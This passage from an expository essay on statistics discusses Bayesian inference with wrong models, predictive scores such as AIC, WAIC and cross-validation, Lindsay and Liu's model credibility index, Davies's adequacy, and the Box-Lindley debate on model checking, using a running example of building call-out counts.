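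In one simulation, the true tree was a star, in which all four lineages meet at a single point. The analysis considered only the three trees that split the species into two pairs. The data contained no information favoring any of these trees. The theory predicts that, with enough data, each tree will receive almost all the probability in a third of data sets, and the simulations confirmed this tendency.

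The other simulation is closer to ordinary research because one of the three trees was correct. The branch separating the two pairs was very short, so the correct tree was only slightly better than the others. The table shows how often the analysis made a serious mistake.

| Length of DNA sequence | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positions | 8.3% of data sets | 3.8% of data sets |
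| 10,000 positions | 25.0% | 16.6% |

With enough data, the method identifies the correct tree, but a tenfold increase in data made both kinds of mistake more common. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable.

These simulations show that misspecification can produce the pattern biologists see, but they don't show that it explains any particular published tree. For some trees, a probability near one is probably justified. A rival explanation is that neighboring positions in DNA influence one another, so the sequences contain less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that this dependence should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes than in noncoding DNA, but the more extreme probabilities come from noncoding DNA.

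Biologists have proposed giving the star tree some prior probability, which amounts to adding a fair coin to the list of hypotheses. This works in the simulation, but a real star tree may be biologically implausible, and the results become very sensitive to the prior. Yang and Zhu also consider the view that the fault lies with the user for leaving out the true model, not with Bayes' rule. They accept that this may be legitimate, but they regard extreme sensitivity to the model as undesirable in any method, and thirty years of work on elaborate models of DNA evolution have not removed the problem.

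### The interpretive problem

On the usual Bayesian interpretation, the probability of a hypothesis is a person's degree of belief that it is true. Someone who is certain that a hypothesis is false should therefore give it a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule will leave it at zero. If that person is certain that every hypothesis is false, all the probabilities should be zero, and the analysis cannot start.

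Vassend (2019), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem. In one of his examples, meteorologists relate the maximum wind speed Y of a tropical storm to its minimum pressure X by the formula

Y = α(1010 − X)^n + error

The formula follows from assumptions that no real storm satisfies, so we know before collecting any data that no values of α and n make it exactly true. Yet a Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to possible values of α and n.

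Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, states the problem as a conflict between three claims: a positive probability expresses a belief that the hypothesis is true, the hypothesis belongs to a certain model, and that model is a strong idealization that is likely or known to be false. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not help, because an honest analyst would give it nearly all the probability and could then barely distinguish between the hypotheses of interest.

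Some statisticians have suggested giving models odds instead of probabilities, because odds compare two models without implying that either is true. Vassend answers that odds raise the same problem. If odds of a thousand to one in favor of the geometric model don't compare how likely the two models are to be true, we still need to explain what they compare.

### Belief about which hypothesis is nearest

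Under Berk's theorem, the posterior probability of a hypothesis can be read as a degree of belief that it is the member of the model nearest to the truth. One member can be nearest even if all are false, so the probabilities can sensibly add up to one. Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, defends using Bayes' rule in wrong models partly along these lines. According to De Blasi, who discussed the paper, Walker treats Bayesian predictions as guesses about the next observation that do not depend on the order of the earlier ones. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then allows him to separate the guesses into a model and a prior without assuming that the data arise that way.

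Vassend objects that the statement "θ is the nearest member" does not give the data a definite probability, so there is no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. In the Poisson model, for example, the nearest member is the one whose rate equals the true mean. So if rate 4 is nearest, it follows only that the true mean is 4, which does not settle how much the counts vary or how many buildings have no call-outs. The Poisson likelihood assumes much more, including a variance of 4.

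In the coin example, the hypothesis 3/4 is closer to the truth than 1/4 exactly when the true probability of heads is above one half. An analyst who starts with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities of heads can calculate the posterior probability that it is above one half. The table shows how much this differs from the posterior probability of the hypothesis 3/4 in the analysis that allows only 1/4 and 3/4.

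| Heads in 100 tosses | Posterior probability of 3/4 | Belief that 3/4 is nearer |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 90% | 58% |
| 52 | 98.8% | 65% |
| 55 | 99.998% | 84% |
| 60 | over 99.9999% | 98% |

Getting 52 heads is weak evidence that a coin favors heads, so 65 percent is a reasonable probability that it does. The ordinary posterior of 98.8 percent is far too high as a probability that one hypothesis is nearer the truth than the other. The intervals that cover the nearest Poisson member only 74 percent of the time likewise overstate the certainty about which member is nearest.

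Vassend proposes that the analyst still assign a probability to θ itself, but use it to measure how likely θ is to be closest to the truth. The model then supplies likelihoods as before. What counts as close depends on the purpose. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms needs the largest error in wind speed to be small, and knowledge of storms may rule out all steeply sloping lines. Someone who wants a line to be exactly right for at least one pressure might prefer steep ones. Likewise, the geometric distribution is much nearer the truth than the Poisson in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the Poisson is slightly closer for the share of buildings with five or more call-outs (0.37 against 0.33, when the truth is 0.35). Vassend concludes that a rational probability can depend on a person's goals as well as on the evidence, which most Bayesians deny.

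This interpretation gives the prior a clear meaning. Someone with no information about the coin can reasonably give each hypothesis an even chance of being nearer the truth. But it does not justify moving from there to 98.8 percent after 52 heads. Vassend concentrates on priors and acknowledges that his interpretation may sometimes justify a different updating rule, because the standard arguments for Bayes' rule assume that probabilities are beliefs about what is true. His *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (2016) also argues that Bayesians can more easily accommodate judgments about which of two hypotheses is closer to the truth than judgments that a hypothesis is approximately true in an absolute sense.

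### Belief on the supposition that the model is true

Sprenger reads a posterior probability as the degree of belief a person would have if they supposed that one of the hypotheses in the model was true, rather than as their actual degree of belief. People reason this way about simpler cases. They agree that a fair die has a 1/36 chance of giving two sixes in two rolls, even if they think no die is perfectly fair.

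Lindley's notation already allowed for this, since the model M in his conditional probabilities could be a mere supposition. But if the background knowledge K includes the knowledge that M is false, M and K contradict each other, and the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Sprenger avoids this by treating conditional belief as basic and setting aside any background knowledge that conflicts with the supposition. The supposition also fixes the likelihoods, because in any world where a hypothesis governs the coin, that hypothesis gives the chance of each result. It does not fix the prior probabilities, and Sprenger accepts that Bayesians may choose these in different ways.

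This interpretation makes sense of the coin example. If the probability of heads were either 1/4 or 3/4, then 52 heads would be 81 times as probable under 3/4 as under 1/4, and it would be right to be 98.8 percent sure of 3/4. Odds of a thousand to one in favor of the geometric distribution are also correct for someone who supposes that the counts must follow one of the two distributions.

Vassend argues that belief on a false supposition and belief about closeness to the truth are two versions of the same thing. To judge what would be true if the model held, a person imagines the most similar world in which it does, and the hypothesis that is true there is the one closest to the truth here. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, thinks this is basically right but that the technical details need correction. In the coin example, the equivalence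 depends on when the person makes the supposition. Someone who takes the 52 heads as evidence about the real coin, and then asks which of the two hypotheses would hold in the most similar world, gets 65 percent. Someone who supposes from the start that the coin obeys one of the hypotheses, and treats the tosses as coming from such a coin, gets 98.8 percent. Sprenger's posterior probabilities are calculated in this second way.

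The disadvantage is that they are no guide to what to believe about the real coin. After 52 heads, the two-hypothesis analysis gives the next toss a 74 percent probability of heads, and anyone who bet on that basis would lose money. Sprenger compares the analyst to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball from gravity alone and then corrects the answer for air resistance. He says that how to make such corrections is an open question for all scientific models, Bayesian or not. That is fair, but the engineer knows roughly how air resistance changes the path. The analyst has no similar rule for correcting a posterior probability of 98.8 percent to 65 percent, and could calculate the 65 percent only with a larger model.

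### The posterior as a way to stabilize estimates

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), do not treat the posterior as a belief about which model is true. They regard the prior as part of the model, open to testing like the rest, and as a device for regularization, which means limiting overfitting. The most probable parameter value in the posterior is the one that maximizes

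log likelihood + log prior

so the prior acts as a penalty on values that the analyst considers extreme.

The earlier estimates of each building's rate show the benefit. A gamma prior that matched the real variation in rates pulled the estimates toward the overall mean, which made them more accurate. This improvement doesn't require anyone to believe the prior, and an analyst can check for it by comparing the estimates with later records.

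Working scientists commonly take a similar view. In *Do we need to believe in generative models?*, Peixoto (2021) discusses a model that sorts the members of a network into groups and assumes that the groups alone determine how likely any two members are to be connected. If location determines the connections instead, the model is false, but the groups it finds will correspond to regions of space, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve. Peixoto compares this to a file compression program, which uses a statistical model to shrink files although nobody thinks the model produced them. He adds that realism matters more when researchers want to explain a pattern, for instance to learn whether groups in a social network arise because similar people seek each other out or because people meet through mutual friends.

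Savage and Lindley recommended Bayes' rule because a coherent person's beliefs have to follow it. That argument no longer applies if the posterior does not express anyone's beliefs, so Bayesian methods then have to be justified by how well they perform, like any other method. This approach also works better for some questions than for others. The maintenance firm wants accurate rates and can ignore the odds between the Poisson and geometric models. But a biologist usually cares more about the tree than about the lengths of its branches, and so wants to interpret the tree's posterior probability.

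## Measuring how well a model approximates the truth

Someone who uses a wrong model for its predictions, and not as a statement of belief, needs a way to measure how good those predictions are. Betancourt (2015) derives one such measure and shows that many standard methods for comparing models estimate it. These methods can rank models, but the best of them may still be poor, so statisticians have also proposed ways to judge a single model.

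### Why Betancourt chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Many measures of the distance between two distributions require extra information, such as how far apart two outcomes are. Betancourt wanted a measure that works for any kind of data, and this restricts him to a family called f-divergences:

D(p, q) = Σ p(y) f(q(y)/p(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = −log r gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Setting f(r) = |r − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any event.

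He selects the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it adds up across independent observations, so the divergence for 100 buildings is exactly 100 times the divergence for one. Total variation does not add up this way. In the counts example, the total variation for the Poisson distribution with mean 4 is 0.26 for one building, and it can never exceed 1 however many buildings there are.

Reversing the order of p and q gives another f-divergence that adds up in the same way, so Betancourt needs a separate argument for the order. KL(q, p) averages over the outcomes that are likely under the prediction q, so it hardly penalizes q for giving no probability to outcomes that really happen. Suppose a forecast has the correct proportions for zero to nine call-outs but gives no probability to ten or more. Its KL(q, p) is only 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the Poisson distribution, although 7.5 percent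 of buildings have ten or more call-outs. KL(p, q) averages over what actually happens, so it is infinite for this forecast.

A drawback of the measure's generality is that the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If a building reports six call-outs, a forecast that gave a probability of 0.1 to six and 0.9 to five gets the same score as one that gave 0.1 to six and 0.9 to sixty. A firm that sends repair crews would not consider these forecasts equally good. Betancourt's argument therefore supports the divergence as a default for people with no particular use in mind, but it does not show that everyone should prefer it.

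### The part of the divergence that data can estimate

Nobody can compute KL(p, q) in practice, because it requires the unknown p. As in maximum likelihood, Betancourt drops the part of the divergence that depends only on p, which is the same for every model, and keeps the expected log score, Σ p(y) log q(y). We can estimate this by averaging the log scores of the observations.

In the counts example, the expected log score per building is −2.50 for the geometric distribution with mean 4 and −2.85 for the Poisson. Their divergences from the truth, 0.05 and 0.40, differ by the same 0.35. The true process would score −2.45, but the analyst cannot know this, and a score of −2.50 could equally come from a perfect forecast of a slightly less predictable process. So the analyst can learn that the geometric is better than the Poisson by 0.35, but not how far either is from the truth.

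For continuous measurements, the score also depends on the units. Converting lengths from meters to centimeters lowers every log density by log 100, about 4.6. This shift cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's, which is another reason to interpret only differences.

### Estimating the score from one data set

An analyst with many independent data sets could fit the model to one and average its log score on the others. Most analysts have only one data set, so they have to use it both to fit the model and to score it.

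The simplest method evaluates the fitted model on the data used to fit it. This makes the model look better than it is, because maximum likelihood fits the parameters to those observations. For a large sample, the size of the bias follows from the curvature A and the score variance B in the sandwich variance. The total log likelihood at the estimate is higher than at the nearest member by B/(2A) on average. On a new sample of the same size, it is lower by the same amount on average. Reusing the data therefore inflates the total log likelihood by about B/A, or the trace of A⁻¹B if there are several parameters.

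If the model is well-specified, A equals B and the bias is the number of parameters. Subtracting that number from the log likelihood gives the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which statisticians usually multiply by −2. AIC therefore assumes a nearly correct model as well as a large sample. In the counts example, the bias is 3 for the Poisson model and 0.6 for the geometric, but AIC subtracts 1 from both. The error hardly matters for 100 buildings, where the geometric model leads by about 35, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

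Hold-out validation avoids using the same data twice by fitting the model to one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. To estimate a total score for all N observations from N₂ held-out ones, the analyst multiplies the held-out score by N/N₂. This assumes that a model fitted to part of the data predicts about as well as one fitted to all of it. With little data that assumption is false, and the method is biased against complex models, which need more observations to fit well. Betancourt adds that the data must split into separate parts, which rules out many networks, time series and hierarchical models.

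Cross-validation repeats this with different parts held out, so that every observation gets a turn. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the score is

Σ log q(y_i | all observations except y_i)

Each fit in leave-one-out cross-validation uses nearly all the data, which removes most of the bias of hold-out validation. But the analyst may have to fit the model once per observation, and the result can still vary a lot from sample to sample.

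The widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC, approximates leave-one-out cross-validation for a Bayesian model from a single fit. It is proportional to

Σ log [posterior mean of q_θ(y_i)] − Σ [posterior variance of log q_θ(y_i)]

The second sum is the penalty for reusing the data. If an observation's probability varies widely across the posterior, the fit depends on that observation, so it adds more to the penalty. With 100 buildings, the penalty is about 3 for the Poisson model and 0.6 for the geometric. WAIC thus makes the correction that AIC misses without assuming that the model is right, though it does assume that no single observation has much influence on the posterior.

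### The marginal likelihood as a predictive score

Many Bayesians compare models by their marginal likelihoods, the probability each model gave to the whole data set before any data arrived, averaged over the prior. Betancourt points out that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the log score of the prior predictive distribution. Because this distribution does not depend on the data, scoring it on the data causes no bias, as long as the analyst did not adjust the prior after seeing them. The difference between two models' log marginal likelihoods, which Bayesians interpret as evidence for one model over the other, therefore also compares how well they forecast the data.

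The marginal likelihood includes early forecasts made with little or no data, which depend heavily on the prior. Suppose two analysts fit the Poisson model to 100 buildings, both with an exponential prior on the rate, but one prior has mean 4 and the other has mean 1,000. Their posteriors are almost identical, so they make nearly the same predictions for building 101 and get nearly the same cross-validation score. But the second analyst's log marginal likelihood is lower by about 4.5. Almost all of this difference comes from the first building, for which the second analyst expected about 1,000 call-outs.

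The marginal likelihood is thus a sensible score for judging how well a model and its prior would have predicted these data from scratch. It is less useful to the maintenance firm, which already has the records and wants to predict next week. Betancourt also warns that it is a noisy estimate, because the whole data set counts as a single draw from the true process.

### Betancourt's simulation with twelve observations

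Betancourt tested these estimators on his two examples with 12 data points. In one he fitted a constant to data from a quartic curve (misfit), and in the other he fitted a quartic to data from a constant (overfit). He generated many data sets for each, computed the exact score of each fitted model, and compared it with the estimates. For the hold-out estimate, he fitted the model to six points and scored it on the other six. For cross-validation, he held out two points at a time.

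For maximum likelihood, he found that the estimates were noisy and substantially biased in both examples. Hold-out validation did especially badly in the overfit example because a quartic has five coefficients and can pass very close to six points, which leads to a tiny noise estimate and a very poor score on the other six. The estimates for prior predictive distributions in the misfit example were better, but still far too imprecise to separate models of similar quality. The estimates for posterior predictive distributions were much like the others.

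Twelve observations make a hard test, and two examples cannot show how large the errors usually are. Betancourt also measured the error in each model's score separately, while most users care about the difference between two models' scores. He thought the errors would cancel only by luck. In the counts example they partly cancel, because both models are scored on the same unusual buildings. With 100 buildings, the difference in total score has a standard deviation of 16.5, compared with 21.6 if the two errors were independent. His conclusion that choosing a single winner is "somewhat precarious" is therefore reasonable for small samples, but how precarious it is depends on the models.

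### How uncertain a comparison is

Analysts usually report the difference between two cross-validation scores with a standard error, which is √n times the standard deviation of the differences for each observation. For 100 buildings, the geometric model's lead is typically about two standard errors. But a building with 20 call-outs adds 12.5 to the lead, and about one sample in five contains a building with 20 or more. The standard error can therefore be very different in samples with and without such a building.

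Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that these standard errors can be misleading when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when there are fewer than about 100 observations. A more general difficulty is that each observation helps to fit the model for all the others, so the terms in the sum are not independent, and no formula for the variance of the sum is unbiased in every case.

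Leave-one-out cross-validation can mislead when two models are similar. Suppose that two regressions differ only because one includes an extra variable, which has no real effect. Let z be the estimated coefficient of this variable divided by its standard error. In large samples, the leave-one-out estimate of the larger model's advantage is about z²/2 − 1, but its real advantage on new data is about −z²/2. The larger model therefore looks best in the samples where it predicts worst. The estimate favors the larger model whenever |z| exceeds 1.41, which happens in 16 percent of samples however large they are. Sivula and colleagues proved that the skewness of the estimate's error does not disappear in this situation, and their simulations showed the same negative relationship between estimated and real advantage. They also point out that choosing the wrong model does little harm, because the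 two predict almost equally well.

Outliers are more troubling, since many statisticians recommend cross-validation for cases where no model is true. When Sivula and colleagues moved one observation 20 standard deviations away from the value the models predicted, the estimated difference between the models could be too large, too small or have the wrong sign. They advise checking and improving badly fitting models before comparing them.

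Comparisons can also fail when the assumed form of the model is correct. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, examined the Lasso, a regression method that shrinks coefficients toward zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. They simulated data from a linear model with ten coefficients, six of them zero, and compared two Lasso fits with slightly different amounts of shrinkage. Confidence intervals for the prediction error of a single fit were accurate, but intervals for the difference in error between the two fits were much too narrow, even with samples of up to 100,000 observations.

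The difference between the fits shrinks as the sample grows, so even a small instability can dominate it. If a coefficient is close to the point where the Lasso sets it to zero, changing one observation can determine whether the two fits differ in that coefficient. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, did not have this problem. Bayle and colleagues also give a safer interval, which combines separate intervals for the two models' errors. If one model's error is between 4.0 and 4.4 and the other's is between 4.2 and 4.6, each with 97.5 percent confidence, the first error minus the second is between −0.6 and 0.2 with at least 95 percent confidence. This interval remains valid for the Lasso but can be much wider than necessary.

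Bayesian comparisons have another source of error because analysts usually approximate the posterior with a finite number of random draws. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) ran several methods of computing cross-validation scores 100 times on each of 37 combinations of models and data. When the model was too narrow for the data, refitting it for every held-out part, which most researchers treat as exact, gave total log scores that were too low by 17 in one case and 78 in another. An observation far out in the tail gets most of its predictive probability from rare parameter values, and a typical set of draws contains none of them. Increasing the draws from 4,000 to 16,000 only reduced the error of 78 to 69. Such errors can make a narrow model look worse than it is. Vehtari and Bockting propose checks that flagged these failures and a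 method that was more accurate, which combines draws from the full fit and the refits.

Some applied researchers already interpret their scores cautiously. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for astrophysical model comparison using gravitational-wave background data* (2026) compares explanations for a faint background of gravitational waves. One model scored highest, but the comparison had only five terms, one for each frequency band. The paper therefore does not treat the lead as a formal test result and concludes that the data give no strong evidence of a difference in predictive accuracy.

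### The sample size at which a model's falsity shows

The firm cannot tell from a ranking whether its best model is good enough. An ordinary test of fit cannot settle this either, because with enough data it will reject any model that is even slightly wrong. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, assume that the model is false and measure how well it approximates the truth by the sample size needed to reject it. Their model credibility index, N*, is the sample size at which a test at the 5 percent level rejects the model half the time. Samples much smaller than N* are hard to tell apart from samples generated by the model.

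Lindsay and Liu illustrate N* with the blood pressures of 1,239 women. In a plot, a normal distribution appears to fit well except in the tails, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejects normality with a p-value of 0.0016. Lindsay and Liu then drew smaller samples from the 1,239 values. The test rejected normality in only 13 percent of samples of 100 and in half the samples of 315, so N* is 315.

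The index N* and a test statistic can rank a model's fit to two tables in opposite orders. A chi-squared test of independence gives a statistic of 138 for a table of hair and eye color for 592 people, and 569 for a table of income and number of children for 25,263 families. Yet independence describes the families much better, with an N* of 425 compared with 32 for the first table. The test rejects independence so decisively for the families only because there are so many of them.

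N* also depends on the test. Other tests of normality gave values of 220 and 240 for the blood pressures. Some differences between tests are irrelevant to researchers. The heights of 2,603 women, recorded to a tenth of a centimeter, passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but failed it decisively when Lindsay and Liu rounded them to whole centimeters. They therefore recommend choosing a test sensitive to the errors that matter for the researcher's purpose.

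In the counts example, suppose the firm knows that the mean is 4 and wants to predict how many buildings will have no call-outs. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability that two or more of 15 buildings have none is 3 percent, while the true probability is 51 percent. A test that rejects the Poisson distribution when two or more buildings have no call-outs therefore has an N* of about 15.

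Estimating N* reliably takes a sample at least ten times as large, so the index is most useful when there are enough data to show clearly that the model is false. *The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) uses a related idea to widen intervals, basing inference on a sample size too small to reject the model, even if more data are available. If the firm treated its 100 buildings as 15, a 95 percent interval for the probability of no call-outs under the Poisson model would run from about 0.003 to 0.106. This is far wider than the earlier interval, 0.009 to 0.036, but still just misses the true value of 0.111.

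### Models whose data resemble the real data

Lindsay and Liu built on the work of the statistician Laurie Davies, who avoids assuming a true distribution. According to *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, Davies wants a model to approximate the data rather than an unknown process behind them. He calls a model adequate if typical data sets simulated from it look like the real one. "Model" here means a single distribution, such as the Poisson with rate 4, because nobody can simulate data from a whole family of distributions at once.

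To make "look like" precise, the analyst chooses features of the data and calculates the range of values each would normally take under the model. In *On p-values*, Davies (2016) uses four features for normal distributions: the mean, the variance, the most extreme value and the overall shape. The approximation region contains every combination of mean and standard deviation for which all four features of the real data fall within these ranges.

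Suppose the firm's 100 buildings average 4 call-outs each, and 11 have none. An average of 4 is typical for Poisson rates from about 3.6 to 4.4, but 11 buildings without call-outs is typical only for rates from about 1.7 to 2.9. No rate satisfies both conditions, so the region is empty and no Poisson distribution is adequate. Geometric distributions with means from about 4.3 to 5.1 satisfy both conditions and are therefore adequate. Maximum likelihood, however, selects the geometric distribution with mean 4, which is not adequate because it would normally produce more than 11 buildings without call-outs.

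In a real example of this, Davies (2024), in *Statistics*, fitted normal distributions to the number of semesters that 258 students took to complete their studies, using features less sensitive to outliers. Some normal distributions were adequate, but the one with the data's mean and standard deviation was not.

An approximation region can look like a confidence region, but it can shrink because the model fits badly. For measurements of copper in drinking water, Davies found that normal distributions with means from 1.945 to 2.087 milligrams per liter were adequate. When he lowered the smallest measurement from 1.7 to 1.267, the region shrank to a single point. Davies interprets this to mean that hardly any normal distribution still resembles the data. A confidence region that small would imply that the mean was now known almost exactly, even though the change had created an outlier.

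Adequacy in this sense depends on the sample size. With only a few buildings, almost any reasonable distribution produces data like the firm's, so the firm learns little by finding that its model is adequate. Lindsay and Liu designed N* to avoid this dependence. Davies's approach is more natural for a data set that will never be repeated, such as the carbon flows from the Harvard Forest, where it is unclear what a true distribution would be.

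The analyst also chooses the features and must exclude some, as the American statistician John Tukey pointed out to Davies. Nearly every value drawn from a normal distribution is an irrational number, while every recorded measurement has finitely many digits. A strict comparison would therefore reject all normal distributions for a reason of no practical interest. Tukey thought deciding which features to exclude would require debate.

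### How the ranking depends on the question

Although the geometric distribution is nearer the truth overall, a firm may need to know only one probability. The table compares the two distributions, both with mean 4, on three questions. For each question, N* is roughly how many buildings a one-sided 5 percent test of that probability would need to reject the distribution half the time.

| Call-outs in a week | Truth | Poisson | Geometric | N*, Poisson | N*, geometric |
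|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.200 | 15 | 50 |
| Exactly two | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.128 | 130,000 | 740 |
| Ten or more | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 22 | 250 |

The Poisson distribution gives an almost perfect probability for exactly two call-outs, but this is a coincidence. The Poisson probabilities start below the true ones at zero and happen to overtake them near two. A firm that only wanted this probability would still do better with the Poisson distribution, but it would have no reason to expect the same accuracy if the mean changed.

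An analyst who is interested in one event can apply the log score to that event alone. When the event is a building having exactly two call-outs, the divergence from the truth is 0.00001 for the Poisson distribution and 0.0017 for the geometric, so the ranking reverses. Gerda Claeskens and Nils Hjort proposed a related method in 2003, the focused information criterion, which selects the model with the smallest estimated error for a quantity the researcher chooses in advance.

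Scores of this kind use less of the information in the data, so they need larger samples. The geometric distribution's overall lead averages two standard errors with about 90 buildings, but the Poisson distribution's lead on exactly two call-outs needs about 4,100 buildings to reach that level. A firm with 100 buildings could not tell from its own records that the Poisson distribution is better for this question.

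A more serious objection is that people can choose the question to make a model look good. For single counts from zero to nine, the Poisson distribution's probabilities are closer to the truth only at two and seven. Someone who wanted to promote the Poisson model could report just those. Davies's features and Lindsay and Liu's tests can be abused in the same way, since an analyst can leave out whichever feature the model gets wrong.

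Always using the overall log score would prevent this, but that score also reflects a choice about which errors matter. It penalizes the Poisson distribution heavily for rare buildings with 20 call-outs, which may be irrelevant to a firm that passes such buildings to a contractor. A better safeguard is to choose the question based on the intended use before calculating any scores. A firm that plans to skip buildings with no call-outs has a reason to ask about them, but it would struggle to justify asking about buildings with exactly seven call-outs.

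## Whether a model can be rejected without an alternative

The scores in the last section compare models. An analyst can also check whether a single model could plausibly have produced the data. Box thought science depends on such checks, whereas Lindley thought nobody should give up a model until a better one is available. Both used Bayes' rule to estimate parameters, so they disagreed only about how to discover that a model is wrong.

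### Estimation and criticism

In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), Box distinguished two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. In estimation, statisticians assume a model and work out what the data imply about its parameters. In criticism, they check whether the data look like something the model would produce. Box believed that scientists alternate between the two, and that statisticians had caused themselves trouble by looking for a single method to do both. He restated the argument in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982).

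He counted the prior as part of the model. If A stands for all the assumptions, the joint distribution of the data y and the parameter θ splits into two factors:

p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A)

The first factor is the posterior, which Box used for estimation. It is calculated assuming A, so it cannot provide evidence against A. The second is the prior predictive distribution, which Box used to criticize the model. He added up the predictive probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the one that occurred. If the total is very small, the model is open to question.

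In his example, an experimenter plans to run ten trials, each of which succeeds with unknown probability θ. The prior for θ is a beta distribution with mean 0.2 and as much weight as 20 earlier trials. If three trials succeed, the total is about 0.49 (the paper prints 0.42), and there is no reason to doubt the model. If eight succeed, the total is 0.0013, and the posterior mean is 0.4, between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed success rate of 0.8. Bayes' rule produces this compromise without any warning that the prior and the data conflict. The conflict is easy to see with one parameter, but it may not be in a complicated model.

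The order of the results is another example of this. The posterior depends only on how many trials succeeded, so it would be the same if all eight successes came first and both failures last. A reader who saw that order might suspect that the trials are not independent. Only 2 of the 45 possible arrangements separate the successes from the failures completely, which has a probability of 0.044 if the trials are independent.

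Box also considered a prior concentrated almost entirely at 0.2, which might suit someone spinning a five-sided top that seems well balanced. The posterior then stays near 0.2 whatever the data. The predictive distribution becomes binomial, and the check becomes the standard significance test, which gives 0.00008 for eight successes. Box thought this was the best justification for significance tests.

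Box applied the same check to a published analysis. Shrinking coefficients by ridge regression is equivalent to using a prior that favors small coefficients. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard, who introduced the method, had chosen an amount of shrinkage for one data set by other means. Box found that data as far from the implied prior as theirs had a probability below 0.01, and concluded that they had shrunk the coefficients too much.

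Some Bayesians would rather check a model by listing its rivals and calculating the posterior probability of each, including the model itself. Box replied with an example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks safe, but a fourth that nobody has thought of may be a thousand times as probable as the other three together. Including it would have reduced the third model's probability to about 0.001. Checking the third model against the data might have exposed its faults and suggested the fourth. A method that requires a complete list of models at the start leaves no room for discovery, which Box considered the main purpose of science.

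People can see patterns in almost any data, and he wanted these checks to give a rough idea of which patterns were too strong to be noise. Often a graph is enough for this. He did not want people to use the checks as formal tests with a fixed threshold.

### Lindley's reply

In response to Box's 1980 paper, Lindley argued that a small probability does not by itself count against a model. In the counts example, even the true process gives the exact counts from 100 buildings a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁶, because there are so many possible data sets. An analyst has reason to abandon a model only if some other model in a larger world gives the data a higher probability. If none does, the analyst should keep the model and accept that something surprising has happened.

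Lindley later compared this to voting. He wrote that people who refuse to vote because no candidate meets their requirements miss the point, since they should choose the best one available, "even if awful".

This explains why scientists keep using theories that have failed a test. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept using the theory for more than fifty years, until Einstein provided a better one. But the example also supports Box, because astronomers knew about the discrepancy long before they had a successful alternative, and explaining it became an early test of Einstein's theory.

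Lindley also objected that Box's checks depend on data that never occurred. If the experimenter with eight successes in ten trials had planned to stop at the eighth success instead of after ten trials, the data and the posterior would be the same. But Box's total would rise from 0.0013 to 0.040, because it would include very long series of trials, which are also improbable. Box accepted that the total depends on the stopping rule and thought this was appropriate, because one can't judge whether a result is unusual without knowing what else could have happened. When asked where his priors came from, Lindley asked where the other side got its list of possible results. Scientists often stop because they run out of time, money or plants, and it is then unclear what they would have done otherwise.

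The statistician Tom Leonard heard both men argue their positions at a series of seminars in Madison. In *Some Philosophies of Inference and Modelling*, Leonard (1981) pointed out that Box's check can treat two models differently even if they give the data the same probability. Suppose that a building reports ten call-outs. The Poisson distribution with mean 4 gives this a probability of 0.0053, and so does a distribution that makes every count from 0 to 188 equally likely, so the result favors neither. But Box's total is 0.008 for the Poisson distribution and 1 for the other, under which no possible count is less likely than another. Passing the check is therefore no sign of a good model, since a vague model can pass easily and still predict badly.

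Lindley could handle the binomial example without a significance test. Suppose the experimenter had given probability 0.95 to Box's prior and 0.05 to a prior that treats all values of θ as equally likely. After three successes, the probability of the second prior falls to 0.03, so Box's prior still dominates. After eight successes, it rises to 0.81, and the average value of θ rises from 0.40 to 0.68. This approach detects the conflict and, unlike Box's check, also corrects the estimate. However, it protects only against a poor prior for θ. It would not reveal that the successes came in one unbroken run unless the experimenter had also allowed for dependence between trials.

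### Checks aimed at a particular fault

Box's own work suggests that checks are not entirely free of alternatives. In *The Duality of Diagnostic Checking and Robustification in Model Building*, Bailey and Box (1980) proposed a way to design a check for a fault that the analyst fears. The analyst describes the fault by a parameter β, which takes the value β₀ if the model is right, and calculates

g(y) = d log p(y | β) / dβ at β = β₀

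The analyst can measure how quickly the probability of the data rises as β moves away from its assumed value. If the probability rises unusually fast compared with what the model predicts, the analyst should consider other values of β.

In the counts example, an analyst might fear that rates vary between buildings. The negative binomial family describes such variation, with β equal to one over the size and β₀ = 0 for the Poisson distribution. With the mean λ known, the formula gives

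g(y) = ½ Σ [(k_i − λ)² − k_i]

The statistic g compares the variance of the counts with their mean, which are equal in a Poisson distribution. For 100 buildings with mean 4 and variance 12, g is 400. If the counts were Poisson, g would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 28.

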